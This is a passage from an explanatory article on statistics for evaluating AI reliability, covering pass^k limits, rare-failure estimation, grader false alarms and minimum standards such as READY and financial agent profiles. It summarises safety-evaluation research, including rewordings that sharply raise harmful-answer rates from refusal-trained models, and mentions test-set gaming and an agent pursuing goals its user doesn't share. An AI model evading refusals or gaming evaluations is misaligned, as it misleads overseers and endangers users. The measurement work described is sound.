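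Adding tasks doesn't solve this. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, for tasks drawn at random with n runs of each, the counts of successes determine pass^1 to pass^n (the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ). In general, they don't determine pass^k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. The same limit applies to pass@k.

They also measured the size of the uncertainty, using 10,000 stored runs per problem from one model on 128 mathematics problems. Even with unlimited problems of the same kind, 16 runs per problem would only show that the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was between 0.003% and 7.6%. The estimate from the stored runs was about 3.1%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. More runs per problem can therefore greatly reduce uncertainty that would remain however many problems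 were added.

Singh and Singh also give simple limits on the chance that every run fails, which need only the share of tasks that failed all n runs. Swapping success and failure gives limits on pass^k. Let X be pⁿ, the chance that n runs of a task all succeed. The average of X over tasks is pass^n, and p^k equals X^(k/n). If k is larger than n, two things follow:

- X lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power above 1 can't make it larger. Therefore pass^k is at most pass^n.
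- The average of such a power is at least the power of the average, a fact called Jensen's inequality. Therefore pass^k is at least (pass^n)^(k/n).

The team doesn't know pass^n exactly, but it can count the tasks on which all n runs succeeded and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval from a to b. With at least 95% confidence,

a^(k/n) ≤ pass^k ≤ b

The table applies this to a test of 100 randomly drawn tasks with ten runs each.

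| Runs in a row (k) | pass^k if 90 tasks had no failures | pass^k if all 100 had no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 20 | 67.9% to 95.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 100 | 14.4% to 95.1% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 to 95.1% | 2.5% to 100% |

Testing can refute a claim of high reliability over many more runs than anyone has made, but it can't confirm one without further assumptions. The upper limit holds for any k above ten, so if a system got through ten runs on only 90 of 100 tasks, that result refutes a vendor's claim that it gets through 1,000 runs on 99% of tasks. But the lower limit falls towards zero as k grows. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs are compatible with a system that would get through 1,000 runs of a given task only 2.5% of the time.

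For a given pass^n, the upper limit is correct for a steady system and the lower limit for an erratic one. The number of successes on each task can narrow the range, since a system that succeeds five or six times out of ten on many tasks isn't steady. If k is far above n, though, the range usually stays wide.

Analysts can get a single number by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. Singh and Singh tested a common choice, the beta distribution, on four sets of results. On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, the beta distribution understated the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. That whole share came from one problem, which the AI model solved in 13 of 10,000 runs. A smooth curve fitted to the other 126 problems does not indicate that such a problem exists. Rare failures would present the same difficulty. If a system failed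 one task 13 times in 10,000, it would still get through 64 runs of that task without a failure 92% of the time.

### A guarantee for a fixed set of tasks

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, addresses the same uncertainty for a fixed set of tasks. His method considers every possible distribution of success probabilities, discards those that fit the observed counts too poorly, and reports the lowest and highest values of a measure among the rest. He proves that the 95% intervals contain the true values at least 95% of the time, for any number of tasks, any number of runs and any success probabilities. The guarantee covers all such measures at once, including pass@k and the share of tasks with p above one half, so researchers can choose a measure after seeing the data.

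The usual alternative, the *bootstrap*, has no such guarantee. It draws tasks from the test at random, with replacement, thousands of times, recalculates the measure each time and reports the middle 95% of the results. In Ye's simulations, it fell demonstrably short of 95% coverage in 41 of 135 settings, mostly those with only 32 runs per task. These settings used a measure closely related to pass@k for k between 20 and 100. The bootstrap treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate, so a task with no successes in 32 runs counts as impossible, even though its p could easily be 0.02, which would make its pass@100 about 87%.

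The bootstrap can still be used for average scores. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues with 99 tasks and five runs each, bootstrap intervals for new tasks contained the true average about 95% of the time.

Ye's guarantee comes with wide intervals. With 30 tasks, those for the measure closest to pass@100 were 0.32 to 0.39 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals are also more conservative than necessary, since the condition that ensures coverage was violated in at most 0.2% of simulated tests, when 5% would have been acceptable.

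Ye found that when k is far above the number of runs, only the lower limit of the interval for pass@k is useful. He applied the method to a small reasoning model with 128 runs on each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The interval for pass@1024 ran from 88.5% to 100%, because any problem the model had never solved might still have a small chance of being solved. For pass^k, only the upper limit is useful, because any task the model has never failed might still have a small chance of failure.

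One of Ye's constraints is that a task with even one failure can't have a p of 1. This is certain, so it uses up none of the 5%. If 90 of 100 tasks had no failures, the system can be perfectly reliable on at most those 90.

### Comparing two systems

A team comparing two systems should give both the same tasks and analyse the difference in scores on each task. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels out.

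Suppose two systems both have Sonnet's variances on 87 tasks, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. With five runs per task, the standard error of the difference is 0.059 if the team treats the two sets of results as unrelated, and 0.029 if it makes a paired comparison by calculating the difference on each task first. With one run per task, the paired standard error would be 0.040. Going from one run to five therefore cuts it by about 27%, compared with 9% for a single system's average, so extra runs help much more in a paired comparison.

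Paired comparisons, which test models on the same problems, don't always show which model is better. When Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with its neighbour this way, 12 of the 15 pairs were too close to call. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, were 0.6 points apart, and the estimated probability that the larger model was really better was 57%.

To compare consistency, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used McNemar's test. They counted the tasks that an agent solved in every run under the new setting but not the old one (b), and the tasks for which the reverse was true (c). The test statistic is

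(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gaining 30 tasks and losing 15 gives 5.0, which is significant, while gaining 18 and losing 10 gives 2.3, which isn't. This test ignores a task that improves from one success in three to two. To pick up such changes, the team also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size. When clearer instructions helped Kimi 2.5, only the Wilcoxon test found a significant improvement.

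Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, does the same for pass@k, estimating it for both models on each prompt and averaging the differences. In a comparison that Ye describes, a model given further reinforcement learning beat its predecessor for k up to 10 but lost to it for k from 61 to 128. A team should therefore choose k before it compares systems, because the choice may determine which one wins. The paired approach works equally well with the estimate of pass^k.

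### When the model changes after the test

Customers usually reach a model over the internet, and the provider can change the model or the software around it without telling them. After such a change, a record of 2,995 clean runs describes the earlier system, and only a new test can show whether it still applies.

A retest can be much smaller if its purpose is to detect a large change. Suppose a system failed in about 1% of cases in its first test. Each month, the team runs 200 newly drawn cases once each and investigates if six or more fail. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm each month is 1.6%. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of an alarm is 94%, but if it has risen only to 2%, the chance is 21%. A month without an alarm therefore can't show that the system is as good as before.

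Rerunning some of the original tasks as well allows a more sensitive, paired comparison with the old results. But a developer may have tuned the new version on those tasks, so they shouldn't be the only check.

Sediqin and colleagues got very different results from two rounds with the same configuration, so a difference between two test sessions doesn't prove that the provider changed the model. An interval calculated from one session doesn't account for variation between sessions. If the runs are spread over several days, the original estimate may reflect that variation.

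### A short procedure

1. Write down the claim, including whether it is about these tasks or future ones, and how many runs in a row have to succeed.
2. Draw the tasks at random from the work the system will really do, and record the model version, settings and dates.
3. Run a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate the between-task and within-task variances. Subtract the within-task variance divided by n from the variance of the observed task averages, because that spread includes luck.
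4. For an average score, spend the rest of the budget mainly on new tasks. For pass^k, run every task at least k times. For a limit on failures, fix the number of runs from the zero-failure table and use a different task for each.
5. Reset the system between runs, spread the runs over several days, and look for outages or stored answers that could link them.
6. Calculate a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval for a simple success rate. For an average over repeated tasks, resample whole tasks if the claim is about future ones, and use only the within-task variance if it isn't.
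7. If k is larger than the number of runs per task, report the range for pass^k, and state the assumptions behind any single forecast.
8. Repeat a smaller test on a schedule and after every announced update, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance.

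## How can very rare failures be estimated?

If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, ten thousand runs will produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they will produce none. A team needs nearly 30,000 clean runs just to rule out a failure rate that high, and measuring the rate takes far more. With direct sampling, which means running the system and counting the failures, the standard error as a fraction of the true failure rate f is

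√[(1 − f) / (N × f)]

for N runs. Getting this down to 10% takes about a million runs if f is 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion if f is one in a billion. Failures this rare still matter in a widely used system. If a million people a day ask questions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, one of them will get a harmful answer on an average day.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

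*Importance sampling* gets more information out of each run by using a different model:

1. Take a related model that produces the same failures as the original, but far more often.
2. Run the related model N times and have a grader mark each answer.
3. For each failed answer, divide the original model's probability of writing exactly that answer by the related model's probability of writing it. This ratio is the answer's weight.
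4. Add up the weights of the failed answers and divide by N.

A failed answer that the related model writes a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the related model can produce every failure that the original can.

In the ideal case, the related model makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. Suppose it fails 10% of the time and every failure has a weight of 0.001. The original's failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. A test with 500 samples will contain about 50 failures, and the relative standard error is

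√[0.9 / (0.1 × 500)] = 0.134

or about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 556,000 runs to be as precise. With only 500 direct runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures at all.

Real weights are uneven, and this can ruin the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

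where r is the related model's failure rate and D measures how unevenly it amplifies different failures. In the ideal case D is zero.

Suppose a medical system makes two kinds of fatal error, overdoses and missed allergies, each in 0.005% of answers. The related model gives overdoses 9.99% of the time but misses allergies only 0.01% of the time, so each overdose has a weight of about 0.0005 and each missed allergy a weight of 0.5. In 95% of tests with 500 samples from the related model, there are no missed allergies and the estimate is about 0.005%, half the true rate. The evaluators would see no sign of the error in their data, because they would have about 50 failures with identical weights. In most of the remaining tests, a single missed allergy raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. Hardly any of the estimates are close to the true rate, even though their average over many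 tests would match it.

### How well importance sampling has worked

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests that the models were trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at normal settings, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. They also used importance sampling, drawing answers from a modified version of each model that complied more often, and matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

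That last figure is hard to check against 10,000 direct samples, which would contain only one harmful answer on average. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful answers in the direct test. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this would remove 37% of requests, and the direct estimates for the rest would average 1.6 in 10,000. The evidence is better at 1 in 1,000, but a typical direct estimate still has a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. For one request, the researchers estimate a rate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

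Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probability they could calculate, such as whether a particular token appears in a short text. A model computes a probability for every token at each step, so the researchers could measure how likely the chosen token was to appear even in texts that didn't contain it. This let them calculate the true probabilities to within about 1%, even for events as rare as one in a billion. They tested their method on 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, using only 128 samples per estimate. For a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

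The method required a separate related model for each event, and preparing that model took far more computing than drawing the samples. For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the whole process still used less than 1/800 of the computing needed for direct sampling. But for a sequence of three words with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it used more than twice as much computing as direct sampling would have. The method also did worse on events that could happen in more ways. It needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling when three words had to appear in a set order, but at most 196 times fewer when any order would do. The largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters and the longest texts were 50 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about long agent runs.

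Long answers are a problem because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model's probability is 1% higher than the related model's at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000. Evaluators also need the probabilities. Angell and colleagues assume access to the model's internal parameters, which a developer has but a hospital using a commercial model normally doesn't.

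### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Evaluators who see only a model's responses can use another method if the failure comes in degrees. They estimate how often the model does something slightly bad, how often those cases turn into something worse, and so on, then multiply the probabilities.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an enormously long response, which wastes computing. In one test, they wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, reached 20,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new response also had at least 878 tokens. This gave them a second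 set of 1,000, all from the worst tenth. The longest tenth of that set reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000.

The staged estimate took 3,700 responses. The same number of direct samples would contain about one response of that length, so their estimate would have a relative standard error of about 90%. The staged estimate's error would be about 17% if the prompts within each stage were independent. The real error is larger because many of the prompts are variations on the same few.

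The team checked the method against direct sampling in four set-ups, repeating the staged estimate five times in each. In every set-up, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

The method needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer. Response length works well, but deleting a database is a yes-or-no outcome, and there may be no near misses to score. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also use a score, repeatedly rewriting part of a text and favouring versions with more extreme values. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues applied this rewriting method to their own single-token events, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

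Angell and colleagues held the request fixed and estimated how often repeated runs would fail, whereas Eshra and colleagues estimated how often a randomly drawn prompt would make Claude fail. Eshra and colleagues' prompts were strings of tokens selected with the help of another model's vocabulary, not questions that people had asked, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the starting prompts with a safety filter. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence".

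### Spending runs on the steps that matter

In a workflow with several steps, the worst results may all begin at a step that complete runs seldom reach. Evaluators can test that step more often if they can start the workflow from any step. Bourigault and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among the steps to best estimate CVaR, the average result in a stated worst fraction of runs. For each step, they calculate an influence s, which is how much a single sampled outcome there typically moves the CVaR estimate. The variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of s²/n over all steps, where n is the number of queries at each step. This variance is smallest when each step's share of the queries is proportional to its influence.

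For example, suppose two steps have influences of 1 and 3, and there are 400 queries. Splitting the queries equally gives a variance of 1/200 + 9/200, or 0.05. Giving the first step 100 and the second 300 gives 1/100 + 9/300, or 0.04. If only one of ten steps matters, giving it all the queries cuts the variance to a tenth of what an equal split gives.

Nobody knows the influences in advance, so the method estimates them from a small pilot. If the pilot misses a rare but serious outcome, the step responsible gets too few queries. In tests on multiple-choice questions, this made the estimates for two of six models worse than those from an equal split. A safer version bases half of the allocation on how often the workflow visits each step. The researchers tested it on a workflow in which a model answers a question about a financial report and then reviews its answer. For Phi-4-mini, one of the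 two models tested, the mean squared error with six model calls per run was 29–64% of the error from complete runs at the same cost.

This method is better suited to estimating the worst 10% of runs than a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, since a short pilot is very unlikely to include such a rare failure. Evaluators can allocate queries to estimate the mean instead when imperfect results are so rare that CVaR follows the mean. In the main tests on financial questions, an allocation based partly on the mean was clearly better in 15 of 16 settings. The method also relies on the same step recurring. The review prompts contained only the question, the latest answer and the model's confidence in it, whereas many agents carry their whole history forward and rarely face the same situation twice.

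### Predicting the worst of many future queries

A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries may want to know how risky the worst of the next 100,000 will be. To estimate this, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

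They first measure each test query's failure probability p and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). If one query in n has at least a given score, then for the highest scores

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

is approximately a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. If the failure probability of the worst query is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by the same amount. In this invented example, it divides the exponent by 1.5.

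| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some were far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a curve fitted to all the queries, instead of only the riskiest, were too low 72% of the time.

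In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Importance sampling could estimate the probability of any harmful answer. Queries other than the worst one also contribute to the risk, because small risks add up over many queries even if none of them looks dangerous.

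The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the riskiest test queries show the shape of the tail. The second assumption fails if the test missed a separate fault. Suppose one query in 50,000 triggers a bug that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the bug, and the fitted line would then not reflect it. Yet the bug has an 86% chance of appearing in the next 100,000 queries. The smooth curve in the study by Singh and Singh had the same weakness and missed one very hard mathematics problem. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't shown that it does.

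*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and instead trains agents to make the method's forecasts more accurate. This could make forecasts more trustworthy, but an agent whose failures are easy to forecast may still fail often.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Most failures need a grader to recognise them, and when failures are very rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a system fails in 1 of 10,000 answers, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000. For every real failure, it will flag about ten good answers, so the measured failure rate will be about 11 times the true one. More runs won't correct this, because they add false alarms in the same proportion. A system that failed a tenth as often would have a measured rate of about 10.1 in 10,000 instead of 11, a difference that few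 tests would detect.

In general,

measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where c is the share of real failures that the grader catches and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that for rare failures the false alarms dominate the error, which is roughly f divided by the true rate. A grader that misses four failures in five makes any failure rate look five times too low, however rare the failures are. The error from false alarms has no such limit, and keeps growing as the system gets safer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 automated graders at the education company MagicSchool, reports that even a 1% false-alarm rate swamps the real failures once a product works well.

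Evaluators can correct for this by solving the equation for the true rate, but they need to know f very precisely. If people check 10,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, the 95% interval for f runs from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. With a measured rate of 11 in 10,000, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 6 in 10,000. Even if evaluators knew f exactly, they would need roughly 400,000 direct runs to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

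A single false alarm can distort an estimate even more in importance sampling. In the ideal case above, the related model writes good answers slightly less often than the original, so they have an average weight of about 1.1, compared with 0.001 for a failure. One false alarm in 500 samples would add 0.0022 to an estimate that should be 0.0001. If the grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in those 500 samples is 36%.

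The simplest remedy is to have a person read every flagged answer before it is counted as a failure. That means reading about 50 answers in the ideal case, or 11 in 10,000 direct runs. But this doesn't catch failures that the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of defect patterns, and concluded that the true rate can't be inferred from a flagged rate near zero. Someone also has to read a random sample of the answers that passed, and if failures are rare, even a large sample may not contain any.

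### The same request in other words

A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different wording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the target models' safeguards. Some rewordings changed the estimated rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

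Direct sampling confirmed the effect, although choosing the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates it somewhat. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. If people used the 25 rewordings of the Phi-4 request equally often, the average rate would be at least 0.7%, thousands of times higher than the rate estimated for the original wording. A team with a limited budget will usually learn more from rough estimates for many wordings than from a precise estimate for one.

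Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to reliably predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so most of that 70% were rewordings of requests they had already tested. Real users will also ask about things that nobody thought to test. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they warn that people may use a more capable model for new purposes, and that attackers can adapt their queries to the model.

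## How should minimum standards be set and reported?

A measured floor becomes a minimum standard only when someone decides what result a system must reach before people may use it. Engineers in aviation and industrial safety have made such decisions for decades. Their numbers cover something narrower than an AI system's mistakes, but their methods for setting them are useful.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

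Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The reasoning starts from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts the rate in the 1970s at about four accidents per million hours and attributes a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. The objective therefore became less than one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that limit, or one per billion hours.

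The target therefore applies to a single way of losing an aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a "catastrophic" condition as one that causes several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rate is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, because it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the way parts back each other up. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable.

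The FAA also distinguishes failures, such as a broken sensor, from errors, such as a wrong specification that makes a program do the wrong thing. Manufacturers look for errors through planned checks on design and construction, known as development assurance. Most of an AI system's mistakes resemble errors more than failures, because the hardware is usually working properly when the system gives a wrong answer. The FAA wants numbers to supplement engineering judgment even for aircraft.

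### Failures per demand

Industrial standards sort protective systems, such as emergency shut-off valves, into safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers count dangerous failures per demand for systems that have to act once a year or less, and per hour for those that act more often.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
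| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | – |

The per-demand figures come from a guide by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The per-hour figures come from Pilz's page on the machinery standard IEC 62061 and cover only random hardware failures. A low failure rate isn't enough to earn a level. The manufacturer ABB lists two further conditions, one on the system's architecture and one that includes how engineers designed it.

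### Why the rates don't carry over

A limit on failures per hour suits aircraft because passengers are at risk for as long as they fly, but the risk from an AI system depends mainly on how many tasks it does. If a system answers 1,000 messages an hour, a limit of one failure per billion hours allows one failure per trillion messages. If traffic then doubles, a system that only just met the limit will exceed it, even though its answers are no worse.

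A rate per demand is closer to what AI evaluators need, but a demand on a shut-off valve is one narrow event with one right response. An AI task might be a single message or an insurance claim with 50 steps. If each step fails one time in 10,000, about one claim in 200 goes wrong.

Organisations can set a minimum standard for an AI system by working backwards from the harm they will tolerate. Suppose a hospital uses AI to write 50,000 discharge summaries a year and will accept an average of one severe error a year reaching a patient. If staff catch 80% of severe errors, the tool can make at most one severe error per 10,000 summaries. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes about 30,000 summaries without a severe error, or about seven months of the hospital's output. A hospital that can't run such a test has to give the tool a narrower job, strengthen staff review, or accept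 a risk it hasn't measured.

### READY: a standard for the agent and its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a standard for an agent together with the people who check its work. In the version they tested, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. Cases below a confidence threshold go to a human reviewer, so the reliability of the whole arrangement is

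(share accepted × success rate on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

The evaluators choose the threshold on half of the test cases, then apply it unchanged to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability on that second half reaches a target set in advance.

The team tried this on 16 systems with 750 questions about past patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to review and was right on about 84% of the rest. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which gives

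0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

with a lower limit of 0.826, so it qualified. GPT-5.4 was just as accurate without review (72.8% against 72.5%), but it had to send 39.2% of cases to people because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2%, just above the target, and failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the target only by sending every case to a person, which hardly counts as using an agent.

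These results depend heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be, because no reviewers took part. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, would have failed if reviewers were assumed to be right less than 89% of the time. Each system also ran only once per case, so the test can't distinguish a steady system from an erratic one.

Chatrath and colleagues include an optional limit on tail risk for work in which some failures are much worse than others. Before seeing the results, evaluators who use it must set the loss from each kind of failure, the fraction of cases that counts as the tail, the limit, and the confidence level. The agent passes only if the upper confidence bound on its average loss in the tail (CVaR) is no higher than the limit. The evaluators also report how many observations the tail contains, since the worst 1% of 375 cases is fewer than four. If there are too few for a precise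 estimate, the verdict is "insufficient evidence".

This rule is sensible, but its upper limit comes from a bootstrap, which can only resample losses seen in the test. If severe failures happen in 0.2% of cases, a test of 375 cases has a 47% chance of containing none, and the upper limit then won't account for them. Counting the cases without a severe failure is safer here, because 375 such cases in a row are still compatible with a severe failure rate of up to 0.8%.

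The main comparison of the 16 systems doesn't include the tail-risk test. The evidence for the rest of READY comes from old records, not from an agent in live use.

### A profile for financial agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want banks to describe every agent in the same format. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. A bank would state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it can and cannot take, and which controls contain it. Changing any of these can invalidate the profile.

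The bank sets minimum results before the runs begin. If the agent misses a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the agent did on average. The draft has no overall score, so good work on routine tasks can't make up for a forbidden payment. The suggested floors for an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime include never trying to make a regulatory filing or contact a customer, and never inventing facts in its reports. That profile would expire after a month, or sooner if the bank changed the model, the tools or the controls.

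The draft also treats human approval as something to test. If approval logs show that staff accept everything by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. In one suggested test, testers insert wrong but harmless proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the staff catch.

Hsu and colleagues leave open how many repeated runs to require, which is a serious gap. An agent that attempts a forbidden action in 1 of every 100 runs on average has a 74% chance of completing 30 runs without an attempt, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. A bank could therefore meet a minimum standard of "no attempts" by testing less. The standard needs to specify a minimum number of runs, or a confidence limit like the one in READY.

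The profile is a working draft from September 2026. The next step is to compile profiles for real deployments, so there is no evidence yet on whether they predict incidents.

### What regulators ask for

In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued guidance on managing model risk, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks have to rely on their broader risk management for these systems. Hsu and colleagues find no measure of an individual agent's reliability in more general rules either. They say the EU's AI Act requires human oversight and robustness for high-risk uses but does not require measuring a deployed agent's reliability, and the US government's voluntary AI risk framework sets no threshold.

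Shyr and colleagues applied draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration to language models, but this does not show that the agency requires manufacturers to test generative systems for repeatability or reproducibility.

### A model report

The report below is for a hypothetical tool that drafts medication lists for patients leaving hospital. The hospital chose k = 5 because staff see the same kind of case about five times a week. All intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

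| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Correct medication lists for adults leaving two named wards |
| Tasks | 200 cases, a random sample of last year's discharges from those wards |
| Runs | 10 per case, each in a new session; crashes count as failures |
| Settings | Exact model and software versions, full prompt, default temperature, read-only access to records |
| Date | 2–6 November 2026; valid for six months or until any change to the settings |
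| Average score | 90.5% (87.2% to 93.8%) |
| Successes per case | 10 of 10 runs: 150 cases; 9 of 10: 20 cases; 8 of 10: 10 cases; 5 of 10: 10 cases; none: 10 cases |
| pass^5 | 81.1% (76.3% to 85.9%) |
| Severity of the 190 failed runs | 150 minor, 37 moderate, 3 severe |
| Cases with any severe failure in ten runs | 2 of 200, or 1.0% (0.1% to 3.6%) |
| Grader error | Pharmacists read all 190 failures and 200 random passes; they found no false failures and 2 missed errors, both minor |
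| Condition 1, set on 1 October | Lower limit for pass^5 at least 75%: met |
| Condition 2, set on 1 October | Upper limit for cases with a severe failure at most 2%: not met |
| Decision | No unreviewed use |

The tool fails the second condition because 200 cases are too few to rule out a rate above the 2% limit, even though the measured rate is 1%. With eight such cases in 800, the tool would have the same measured rate and would just pass.

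The pharmacists' check suggests that about 1% of the passes are wrong, so the true average is probably closer to 89.6%. They didn't read the other 1,610 passes, and one of those could contain a severe error. The ten cases that failed every time are also worth examining. If they share a recognisable feature, such as a particular drug, the hospital can exclude cases with that feature from the tool's work.

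### How a standard can mislead

Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer can raise a score without making the system safer. The simplest way is to adjust the system on the same 200 cases until it passes. To prevent this, READY requires new test cases after any change made in response to the results, and Hsu and colleagues suggest hidden scenarios that change over time. But a vendor could still test many versions and publish only the one that passed. Suppose a version passes if a test shows with 95% confidence that it meets the standard, and 14 versions all fall just short of that standard. If each gets its own independent test, the chance that at least one passes is about even. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tried.

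A tool can also score well on consistency by making the same mistakes every time. The tool in the model report has an outcome consistency of 0.88, partly because it always gets the same ten cases wrong. If it got those cases right half the time, its average would rise to 93.0%, but its consistency would fall to 0.83. A minimum standard for consistency alone could therefore block a better product. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

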